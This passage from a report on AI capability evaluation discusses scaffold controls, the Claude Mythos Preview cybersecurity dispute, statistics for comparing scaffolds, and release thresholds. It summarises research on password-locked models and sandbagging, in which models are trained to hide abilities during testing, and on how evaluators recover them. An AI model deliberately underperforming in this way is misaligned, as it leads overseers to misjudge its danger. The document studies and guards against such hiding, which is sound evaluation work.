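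METR has also added tasks that a program cannot score. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Programming tests may be a poor guide to the best scaffold for such tasks, because the model cannot automatically check whether it is improving.

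The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another new measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on human labour buy the same improvement. If Goose and OpenCode solved equally many tasks but one cost far more to run, their expenditure horizons would differ.

Comparisons between scaffolds are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in METR's estimates of human working time could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would largely cancel out when comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks, but it would matter for a capability threshold set at a fixed number of hours.

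## Claude Mythos Preview: hints, patched code and spending

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally, citing a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave selected companies and open-source projects access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software first. Within days, the security company AISLE replied that small models that anyone can download recovered much of the same analysis, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

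### The case for each side

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's simple scaffold, which ran Mythos in Claude Code with a copy of the program to be searched and a short prompt that essentially asked for a vulnerability. Copies of the model each searched a different file, starting with those the model had rated most promising, and a final copy checked the reports.

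The best evidence for a leap comes from tests that were also run on older models. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model produced 181 working exploits. In another test, Anthropic ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst failure the model could cause on a five-level scale. Mythos reached the top level on ten programs and Opus 4.6 on none. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which is independent of both companies, also calls the model a step up. Outsiders could check few of the flaws Mythos found, because more than 99% were still unpatched and therefore secret.

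AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, points out that Anthropic's own scaffold chose the files, ran the program and filtered the results. AISLE had been finding flaws with a similar system since 2025, using models from several companies. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts the public credits for confirmed flaws. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in FreeBSD, the operating system Anthropic had used as a showcase. In one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, AISLE had five and Anthropic one. Fort accepts that Mythos is almost certainly more powerful in general and does not claim to match it at writing exploits.

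Both companies have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to its models, and a reputation for unmatched ability helps sales. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. AISLE sells a scanning system that works with many models, so it benefits if buyers believe the system matters most.

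### Eight out of eight, and the missing control

For the main test in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE extracted the function containing the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. It gave eight models the function and some context about where the data came from, and asked them to assess it for vulnerabilities. Each model had one call and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. An OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had also showcased was much harder. One of the eight models gave the full analysis and another gave part of it, even though the prompt hinted at what to consider.

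A script that prints "vulnerable" every time would also have scored eight out of eight. The models did better than that, because they described the flaw correctly, but the test could not show whether they would have stayed quiet about safe code. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of them the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran both versions three times per model and added the results to its post:

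| Model | Flawed version flagged | Repaired version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Repaired code makes a demanding negative control because the flaw is almost the only difference between it and the original. Three of the models gave the same verdict on both versions every time, so their verdicts didn't indicate whether the flaw was there. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs, but only three of those were on repaired code. A model that raised a false alarm on repaired code 60% of the time would still get three in a row right about once in 16 tries.

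AISLE's original post included another negative control, a short program that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b correctly called it safe, while GPT-OSS-120b raised a false alarm, the reverse of their results on the repaired function. A model's result on one piece of safe code is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

Evaluators can also use patched code to check a model's output. CyberGym, a benchmark in which models write inputs that crash a program, counts a crash only if the same input does not crash the patched version. This excludes crashes unrelated to the intended flaw.

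### What an alarm is worth

Even a modest rate of false alarms matters when flaws are rare. Let f be the share of functions that are flawed, s the share of flawed functions that a model flags, and q the share of safe functions that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is then:

f × s / (f × s + (1 − f) × q)

In AISLE's test, s is 1 and q is 12/18. If those rates hold everywhere and one function in 1,000 is flawed, a scan of 1,000 functions gives one correct alarm and 666 false ones, so about one alarm in 670 is right. An alarm raises the chance that a function is flawed from 0.1% to 0.15%. For half of the alarms to be right, the model could flag only about one safe function in 1,000.

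Ordinary code would probably produce fewer false alarms than these 666. The repaired function had recently contained a serious flaw and still looked much like the flawed version, whereas most functions in an operating system give a model less reason for suspicion. Fort acknowledges that the prompt may also have encouraged alarms. Running the same prompt on a few hundred randomly chosen functions and having experts check every alarm would give a better estimate of q.

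The calculation also shows how much AISLE helped the models by isolating the function. When a model is given only the flawed function, f is 1 and false alarms cannot occur.

### Leaving the sorting to the system

Fort replied that the result supported the original argument, because a model that raises false alarms needs a system around it to remove them. This is reasonable, since a company buying a scanner cares about the final output. But AISLE now has to show that such a system would work, and the eight-model test is not evidence of that because it didn't include one.

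AISLE soon tested a scanner, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, that goes through every file without being told where to look. One call to a cheap model writes a briefing on the file, a second looks for flaws, and several further rounds challenge each finding. The file with the showcased flaw is about 1,650 lines long. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18.

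Only three of the six models were also run on the earlier test with repaired code. For those three, false alarms on repaired code fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, and detections fell from nine in nine to six in nine. Some loss of detections was to be expected because the scanner had to search a whole file. Both changes are only rough indications because there were just nine runs per condition.

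The 17 out of 18 figure applies only to alarms about this one flaw. A run counted as clean even if the scanner reported nonexistent flaws elsewhere in the file. When AISLE scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings, and some were real flaws that nobody had reported. That is a useful result for less than $100 in model fees. However, the team used unnamed coding assistants for the review, so stronger models may have done part of the sorting.

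*System Over Model, Tested*, an outside rerun by clearbluejar, supplies some of the missing figures. It used AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the showcased flaw. With the model Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. clearbluejar, who teaches a course on building such systems, read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the showcased flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner marked 21 findings as valid, and the showcased flaw was again not among them.

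Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the relevant file, Gemma caught the flaw all 17 times, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the checks in 11 of 14 repeats. The false alarms were more persistent. An extra step, in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar fed in the showcased flaw, the step kept it in all five trials. This is fair evidence for AISLE's view that a better system can make up for a weak model, though the step still needs testing on code its builder had not already studied.

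The prompt for AISLE's scanner also includes a worked example with three flaws. In the ReAct experiments, the similarity of examples to the test task mattered a great deal. A control run that replaced the scanner's example with one containing unrelated flaws would show how much the original helps.

### Hints as a hidden treatment

AISLE's models received the right function as a hint, while Mythos received a whole project, so their results cannot be compared directly. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of hint. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, gave five public models either the whole file or only the relevant function, with eight runs each.

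Naming the right function is trivial when the model sees only one, so the fairest count includes only runs that also explained at least part of how the flaw works. Across Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that count rose for the FreeBSD flaw from two of 24 runs with the whole file to 16 of 24 with the function alone. For the OpenBSD flaw, it rose from none to 16. Gemini accounted for all the remaining failures. Only one of the 32 successes with an isolated function gave a complete explanation by Semgrep's standard.

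A second replication makes it less clear that AISLE's result was due mostly to its hint. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three of its runs. Vidoc, which also sells security software, chose the file but not the chunks. A scaffold can therefore narrow the search to a small piece of code without anyone knowing where the flaw is, as Fort had argued.

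The tests of the FreeBSD flaw line up roughly by how much help the models had:

| What the model or scaffold received | Test | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| The function, with context | AISLE, eight models | 8 of 8 runs |
| The function | Semgrep, three models | 16 of 24 |
| The file, which the model split into chunks | Vidoc, two models | 6 of 6 |
| The file, in AISLE's scanner | AISLE, six models | 13 of 18 |
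| The file, with a plain prompt | Semgrep, three models | 2 of 24 |
| About 50 files, in AISLE's scanner | clearbluejar, two models | 0 of 2 |

The models and scoring differ from row to row, so the table shows only roughly what each kind of help adds. None of these tests included Mythos. A direct comparison would use the same files, prompt, tools and number of runs for Mythos and the public models, and would count false alarms for all of them. Vidoc reports whether the known flaw was found, but not how many false alarms came from the other chunks (41 in the FreeBSD file).

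### A clear jump in writing exploits

The tests so far concern finding flaws, which was only part of Anthropic's claim. The person who ran the FreeBSD experiment regards the exploit, not the detection, as the showcase, according to a reply relayed in a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives exploit-writing as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

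In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

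These benchmarks give the model different amounts of information about the flaw. ExploitBench supplies a flawed program together with the patch that repairs it, so the model does not have to find the flaw. ExploitGym supplies a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. OpenAI runs a third benchmark, CVE-Bench, without giving the model any description or source code. A high score on the first two is little evidence that a model can find flaws, and Epoch AI found no public benchmark that tests flaw-finding on source code and is still hard enough to separate the best models.

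ExploitBench also tests models with and without encouragement. In its baseline runs, the model works alone for up to 300 turns. In its "nudged" runs, the scaffold tells the model to continue if it stops early and warns it to finish as it nears the limit. Each version has three trials. Across both versions, Mythos achieved the most serious level of exploit for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model achieved that level for any flaw in the same scaffold, though one did for two flaws in a private scaffold. Nudged scores belong in an upper bound, because any user can tell a model to keep going. An evaluator comparing models should nudge all of them or none.

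On ExploitGym, Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Counting successes through any flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36, and reduces Mythos's lead from about tenfold to sixfold. The larger totals matter for the upper bound because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

Both models ran in Claude Code with the same prompts and a two-hour limit, so this comparison isolates the effect of the model better than most in the dispute. It does not equalise cost, however, and Fort guesses that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If the two used similar numbers of tokens, one Mythos attempt would cost as much as five Opus 4.6 attempts. Five attempts can on average solve at most five times as many tasks as one, which is 75, less than half of Mythos's 157. Longer attempts might have helped Opus 4.6 more than repeated ones, but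 price alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, though ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

### More flaws found, with more money

Epoch AI's monthly count of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations seems to offer equally striking evidence on finding flaws. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos arrived.

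But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If the number of flaws found grows in proportion to spending, an older model with 3.6 times the money would have produced the same rise. The easiest flaws are usually found first, so the older model would probably have needed more. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget as a control would settle this. Without that control, Epoch AI considers the size of the practical advance in finding flaws unclear. It suspects that Mythos's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, partly because a model that can write an exploit can check its own findings.

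Tools can do some of that checking too. Carlini and colleagues report that, with a program that detects memory errors, Opus 4.6 had sent Firefox's developers 112 reports, all of which proved correct. An older model in a good scaffold therefore already raised no false alarms for that kind of flaw.

Costs quoted for single discoveries are misleading for a similar reason. The run in which Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the search took about 1,000 runs and nearly $20,000, and Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight. Fort makes the same mistake in the small model's favor by comparing the price of its scan of a file already known to contain a flaw with the price of Anthropic's entire search. AISLE's kernel scan, which cost under $100, is the better comparison if the cost of reviewing its findings is included.

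AISLE's tally of credits has the same weakness as the spike in vulnerabilities. It records successes but not the effort spent finding them. Fort accepts that nobody outside Anthropic knows how thoroughly Mythos searched OpenSSL.

### One flaw in curl

The curl project, whose data-transfer software has more than 20 billion installations, received a Mythos scan in May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the project's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, and called the excitement mainly marketing. AISLE lists curl as a customer, so Stenberg is not a complete outsider, but the whole team judged each finding.

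Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos was therefore searching code that had already been patched, so a low count could mean either that it searched poorly or that little remained to find.

The next release showed that many vulnerabilities remained. Arghire reports in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* that it fixed 18. AISLE had found six of them. If all 18 were in the code that Mythos scanned, Mythos had found about 6% of them. That doesn't show that Mythos is worse than its rivals, because many teams searched for weeks after Stenberg's post set off what AISLE calls a wave of research.

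The pattern then repeated. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* reports that AISLE found six more flaws within days. By October, Stenberg was preparing a release with fixes for 22 flaws, one of high severity.

An empty report from a scanner is hard to interpret without a positive control. The curl team could put some repaired flaws back into a private copy of the code and have the scanner search it. The share it found would indicate how far an empty report can be trusted. A model might remember flaws that were already public, so the test should also include some new ones.

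## Which control rules out which explanation

Each control in these experiments tests one rival explanation for a high or low score and leaves the others open. For example, a scaffold can outscore plain retries because of leaked answers. An evaluator therefore has to choose controls to suit the scaffold, and each control adds a condition to the experiment.

| Rival explanation | Control arm | Case | Cost | What it cannot show |
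|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does as well without the scaffold | Bare model | Chemistry tools, which lowered most scores on general questions | Low | Which ingredient caused a gain |
| Any extra text or calls would have helped | Sham scaffold | Placebo thoughts in ReAct | As much as the real scaffold, plus time to write the sham | Whether a drop comes from the missing ingredient or from harmful filler |
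| More attempts or tokens | Compute-matched retries | Voting against debate | As much as the real scaffold | Which method wins at a larger budget |
| Exemplars give away the solution | Swapped or held-out exemplars | ReAct on AlfWorld | One more run and some writing | Whether the originals taught a solution or only the command format |
| The scaffold's code does the task | No-model script | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | Some programming, no model fees | Whether the model could have done the work itself |
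| The scaffold changed the question | Preserved format | Answer options restored in map-reduce | One more run, plus tracing what each call received | Whether any added instructions also helped |
| The test rewards failures | Negative control | Repaired FreeBSD code | Low if a repaired version exists | How often false alarms occur on other material |
| The test cannot detect the ability | Positive control | Models with a password-locked ability | Low with a known solution, high if a model needs training | Whether the test would find an ability hidden in another way |
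| The builder worked harder on one scaffold | Equal tuning effort | Suspected with CORE-Agent and Claude Code | Staff time for every arm | Whether more hours would change the ranking |

The cheapest checks should come first, because a fault in the scorer or the code can make the expensive arms worthless. Running a script, scoring a few prepared submissions and searching the exemplars for test questions require almost no model calls. If the ComtradeBench team had started with compute-matched retries in its original scaffold, it would have paid to compare scores that came largely from its own code.

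For attribution, the simplest scaffold that can attempt the task is a more informative baseline than the bare model. Almost any scaffold will beat a model that has no room to reason, no command line whose output it can see, and no way to manage tasks too long for its context. METR (2024) recommended that every dangerous capability test give the model at least these three things, though it called its guidelines "informed and reasoned guesses".

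None of the experiments described so far seems to have recorded and equalised the hours spent on each scaffold. Gringras came close by using an unoptimised version of every scaffold. That treats them equally, but the results may not apply to a scaffold that someone has spent months improving.

### Positive controls: abilities locked behind a password

When an ordinary model scores low, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. A positive control requires a model that is known to have the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by hiding an ability on purpose:

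1. They took a capable model and a much weaker one, for example a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1 billion.
2. They trained the capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak model otherwise. Most of the prompts without the right password contained a wrong one, so that only the right one would work.
3. They measured the score with the password, which is the ceiling, and without it, which is the floor.
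4. They tried to restore the ability without using the password.

The result can be written as the share of the hidden performance that elicitation recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With an invented floor of 10%, a ceiling of 50% and a score of 42% after elicitation, recovery is 32/40, or 80%.

The main method was fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. On programming and maths problems, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password. When the team fine-tuned on weaker answers from an older 7-billion-parameter model, the locked models often stayed far below their full performance, however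 many examples the team used.

Rewarding correct answers without showing any examples recovered most of the performance on programming. It did worse on maths when the locked model was imitating the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, because the model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

As a near-sham control, the team fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, so a little of the unlocking came from further training of any kind. This effect was small compared with that of training on good examples.

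*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a harder-to-remove lock based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind chosen outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both this lock and the ordinary kind, while activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning removed the circuit-breaking lock. An evaluator who had tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have been too confident in prompting.

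In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team locked some models so that they would hide an ability during testing (sandbagging), and a second team tried to identify them. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on one correct answer to the test task restored it in every locked model. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the unlocked models too, so a jump in score afterward is weak evidence that a model was hiding something. This hardly matters when estimating the upper bound of a model's ability, because the higher score counts in either case.

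A password lock may be easier to undo than an ability that is hidden for some other reason. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The method covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure what tools or scaffolds add. High recovery in these studies isn't evidence that a particular agent scaffold is good.

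An evaluator could run a password-locked model through a scaffold with the password supplied. If the score fell well short of the known ceiling, something in the prompts, tools or scorer would be lowering it. The password must carry no information about the task. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts in general. They consider it fair to bring out a model's French by telling it to act as a professional translator, but pasting in a French–English dictionary supplies the ability.

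Some positive controls take less work because they use published results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's reported scores and to investigate large discrepancies, which can come from a faulty copy of the model. A LessWrong post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that developers show that their private scaffold does at least as well as an established one. These checks can detect a bad setup, but not an ability that everyone has missed.

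### Fixing the plan before seeing the scores

Someone who runs several arms can also choose afterwards which ones to report. The AI Security Institute addresses this in its elicitation protocol, a checklist that standardises experiments across its teams. Researchers have to choose a suitable baseline, specify the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. They also report negative results. The checklist covers elicitation technique too, including finding and fixing egregious failures, using tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms, so two careful teams could follow the checklist and still build scaffolds of different quality.

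The International Network's guidance refers to a protocol that splits the tasks three ways. The evaluator explores with two to five tasks, tunes the scaffold on about 70–80% of them, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a 40-task test, that leaves 8 to 12 tasks, which is too few for most comparisons. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. With a test this small, it would be better to tune on similar public tasks and save all 40 for the final score.

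In preregistration, the evaluator writes down the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, and stores the document with a date stamp. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for AI evaluations with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan, so readers can see what changed. Registration can be private or shared only with a trusted third party, which suits tests whose details could help an attacker.

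The evidence that preregistration reduces false positives comes from medicine and psychology. Carro and colleagues illustrate their protocol with six cases, but five of them apply it to existing studies, so the cases don't show that the protocol would have changed anyone's conclusions.

Gringras, for example, logged the study's departures from its registered plan. The plan allowed 2,048 output tokens per call in scaffolded runs and 1,024 in direct runs, but a configuration error limited both to 1,024. The log also records an added model and a changed statistical method. Gringras had registered one set of questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they didn't measure it and kept them as the negative control. Without the registration, readers could not have known that this control began as a mistake.

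For a claim about a scaffold, the plan should at least specify the model version, the arms, each arm's budget and tuning time, the held-back tasks, the main comparison and the rules for excluding runs.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Power is the chance that an experiment finds a statistically significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two arms with n separate tasks each and a success rate near p, the smallest difference that reaches this power is roughly:

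d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 40 tasks per arm and a success rate near 40%, the smallest difference a comparison can detect with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is 2.8 × √(0.48/40), or about 31 points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. If a scaffold's true effect is 15 points, the measured difference will usually not be significant. Detecting a 10-point effect requires about 380 tasks per arm.

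Running both arms on the same tasks usually reduces the number of runs needed, because the result then depends only on tasks where the arms disagree. Suppose the new scaffold alone solves 15% of all tasks and the old one alone solves 5%. About 155 tasks, each run in both arms, would be enough to detect this 10-point gain, for a total of 310 runs instead of 760. The saving shrinks as the arms disagree more often, and it disappears if success in one arm is unrelated to success in the other.

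McNemar's test is the standard test for paired pass/fail results. Taylor and colleagues used it to check their password locks, requiring the password to raise the score on 100 questions by at least 10 points, with a significant result. A 10-point gain is significant if 15 answers improve and 5 get worse (P = 0.04), but not if 20 improve and 10 get worse (P = 0.10). With only 40 tasks, the test can't reach significance unless at least six results change, and if exactly six change, they must all change in the same direction.

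Repeating each task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, and the International Network recommends it. But running 40 tasks ten times each is less informative than running 400 tasks once each, because the evaluator learns little about tasks outside those 40.

### The best of ten scaffolds

Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on the same 40 tasks and reports the highest score. If each scaffold has a true success rate of 40%, the standard error of one score is √(0.4 × 0.6/40), or 7.7 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 12 points. The top scaffold would score about 52% even though it is no better than the rest.

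The exact figure depends on the tasks. If half of them are impossible and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average is still 40%, but scores vary less from run to run and the winner's score is only about 7 points too high. In either case, the evaluator should stop changing the winning scaffold and run it on fresh tasks. Benchmarks that generate tasks from a random seed, such as ComtradeBench, can produce new versions automatically, but they test the same few skills.

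If fresh tasks aren't available, the evaluator can at least give the baseline as many tries as the agent and count its best one. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents chose training data for a model that handles images and text. Each agent had ten tries per session, and its best try counted. Claude Code averaged 33.7 over three sessions. Ten random selections of data averaged 31.9, and the best of them scored 32.5. The agent beat the random average by 1.8 points but the best random selection by only 1.2, so a third of the apparent gain came from choosing the best try.

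### Testing two ingredients at once

The same study also compared scaffolds for the agent. One scaffold made the agent adapt a published method at every try. Its best session reached 34.9, but its average over three sessions was 34.0, only slightly above the 33.7 average without that scaffold. Another strict scaffold, which required written evidence for each change, lowered the average to 32.9. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that these scaffolds combine several features, including record-keeping and rules about procedure, so the comparison cannot show which feature caused a difference.

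A factorial design can, because it tests every combination of the ingredients. Here is a small one with invented scores, in per cent, for a planning instruction and extra attempts:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sham instruction | 20 | 35 |
| Real instruction | 24 | 55 |

The real instruction adds 4 points with one attempt and 20 with ten, an average of 12. The 16-point difference between those gains is the interaction. Adding only the instruction to the starting point would gain 4 points, and adding only the extra attempts would gain 15, which leaves 16 of the total 35 points unexplained. Naptime's scores on the memory corruption tests followed this pattern.

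A factorial design also needs only half as many runs as two separate experiments. With 190 runs in each of the four cells, the experimenter can compare 380 runs with the real instruction against 380 with the sham, then regroup the same 760 runs to compare the two budgets. However, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point average effect.

### Showing that two scaffolds are about equal

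Many of the controls rule out an explanation by finding no difference, such as when a sham scaffold does as well as the real one. Even if both solve 16 of 40 separate tasks, the 90% interval for the true difference runs from about −18 to +18 points.

An equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside a preset margin, which was 2 points for Gringras. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Gringras's intervals ran from −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both passed. Both intervals also excluded zero, so the small drops in score were probably real.

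Showing with 80% power that two arms are equivalent within 10 points takes about 410 separate tasks per arm, if success is near 40% and there is no true difference. A margin of 2 points takes about 10,000 per arm. Gringras had about 15,000 scored answers for each configuration, but few tests of long hacking tasks could collect that many.

### Which arms to keep when money is short

When the number of runs is limited, cutting arms is usually better than cutting tasks. With 360 runs, nine arms of 40 tasks each could detect only differences of about 31 points or more, and comparing eight of them with the same baseline would have up to about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive. Three arms of 120 tasks each could detect differences of about 18 points, or smaller ones if the arms share tasks.

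For the upper-bound question, the positive control should stay, because a test that cannot detect the ability makes a dangerous model look safe. A negative control for the scorer takes little effort and guards against making a safe model look dangerous. The third arm should be the bare model, or the simplest workable scaffold, with realistic retries and feedback, in case it beats the elaborate scaffold on the held-back tasks. A sham control is less urgent, since it matters little here which ingredient of the scaffold improved performance.

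Compute-matched retries are the first control to run for attribution, because extra attempts are the most common rival explanation. The next arm should be a sham that removes only the ingredient the claim is about. If the claim is about exemplars, swapped exemplars replace the sham. A no-model script is worth adding whenever the scaffold's code makes decisions, and it uses none of the 360 runs.

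## Setting thresholds when capability may be over- or underestimated

Few evaluators can run every control, so developers usually have to make decisions about a model while their estimate of its ability may still be too low or too high.

### What each error costs

If evaluators underestimate a model, its developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. An estimate that is right at release may be too low a year later, because people keep improving scaffolds. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this work by having a model read the logs of an agent's successes and failures and rewrite the agent's scaffold. In tests with GPT-5 mini, the rewritten scaffolds scored higher on average than human-designed ones in all four domains. One small change, a step that stops the agent from submitting an empty answer, raised the pass rate on a set of real software bugs by more than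 2%.

If evaluators overestimate a model's capabilities, the developer restricts a useful model, and defenders could lose help finding bugs. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month. Unneeded safeguards also take up staff and money, and after several false alarms people may ignore a real one.

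Attributing an ability to the wrong source can also lead to bad release decisions. A developer that attributes the ability to its own private scaffold may keep the scaffold secret and release the model. If the ability comes from the model, outsiders will soon reproduce it with a different scaffold. The opposite mistake is to restrict a model when the scaffold's code accounts for most of the ability, as in the planted-flaw experiment.

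### When to restrict a model

Let p be the probability that the model's true capability exceeds the threshold. True capability here means what a realistic attacker could get from the model while the decision stands, including with scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Let C_under be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C_over the cost of restricting a safe one. The expected costs are:

- release: p × C_under
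- restrict: (1 − p) × C_over

Restricting has the lower expected cost when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever p is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The cut-off also determines the safety margin, which is how far below the threshold a measured score has to be before the developer can release the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a 50% success rate. Experience with earlier models suggests that true capability is on average 5 points above the measured score, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 8 points. To keep p at or below 5%, the developer needs:

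margin = 5 + 1.645 × 8 ≈ 18 points

The developer can therefore release the model only if it scores 32% or less. If wrongly releasing a model and wrongly restricting one were equally harmful, the second term would disappear and the margin would be 5 points. The average gap can also be negative, for instance if leaked answers usually inflate the scores, which shrinks the margin. Controls that reduce the uncertainty help avoid both errors. If they halved the standard deviation to 4 points, the margin would fall to about 12, and the developer could release some models that it would otherwise have to restrict.

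How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm is a judgement, and it depends partly on whether the developer can reverse a release. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it. A missed danger might then be only four times as bad as a false alarm, which would raise the cut-off to 20%. A limited release such as Project Glasswing is reasonable at a lower probability of danger than a complete block, because it does less harm if the alarm is false.

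### What a failed sham control changes

Suppose a model scores 40% in a scaffold with an elaborate planning procedure. With the invented numbers above, the best estimate of its true capability is 45%, and p is about 27%. The evaluator then runs a sham scaffold without the procedure, and the model again scores 40%.

The builder's explanation is now wrong, but the model still reached 40%, so p remains about 27% and the developer should still restrict the model. The result might even justify raising p, because the scaffold evidently lacks a working planning procedure, and someone may add one later.

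A failed negative control has a very different effect. If the scorer had been accepting invented answers and the correct score is 20%, the best estimate falls to 25% and p to less than 0.1%. The developer could then release the model as far as this danger is concerned. Before using a sham result to dismiss a warning, an evaluator should therefore check whether the result casts doubt on the score or only on the explanation for the score.

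### Whose best effort should count

METR's 2024 guidelines recommend using the highest-scoring version of the model and scaffold. Their aim is to estimate what a moderate amount of further work could bring out, without making the evaluator do all of that work. The method depends on sorting the failures that remain after some basic elicitation:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
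|---|---|---|
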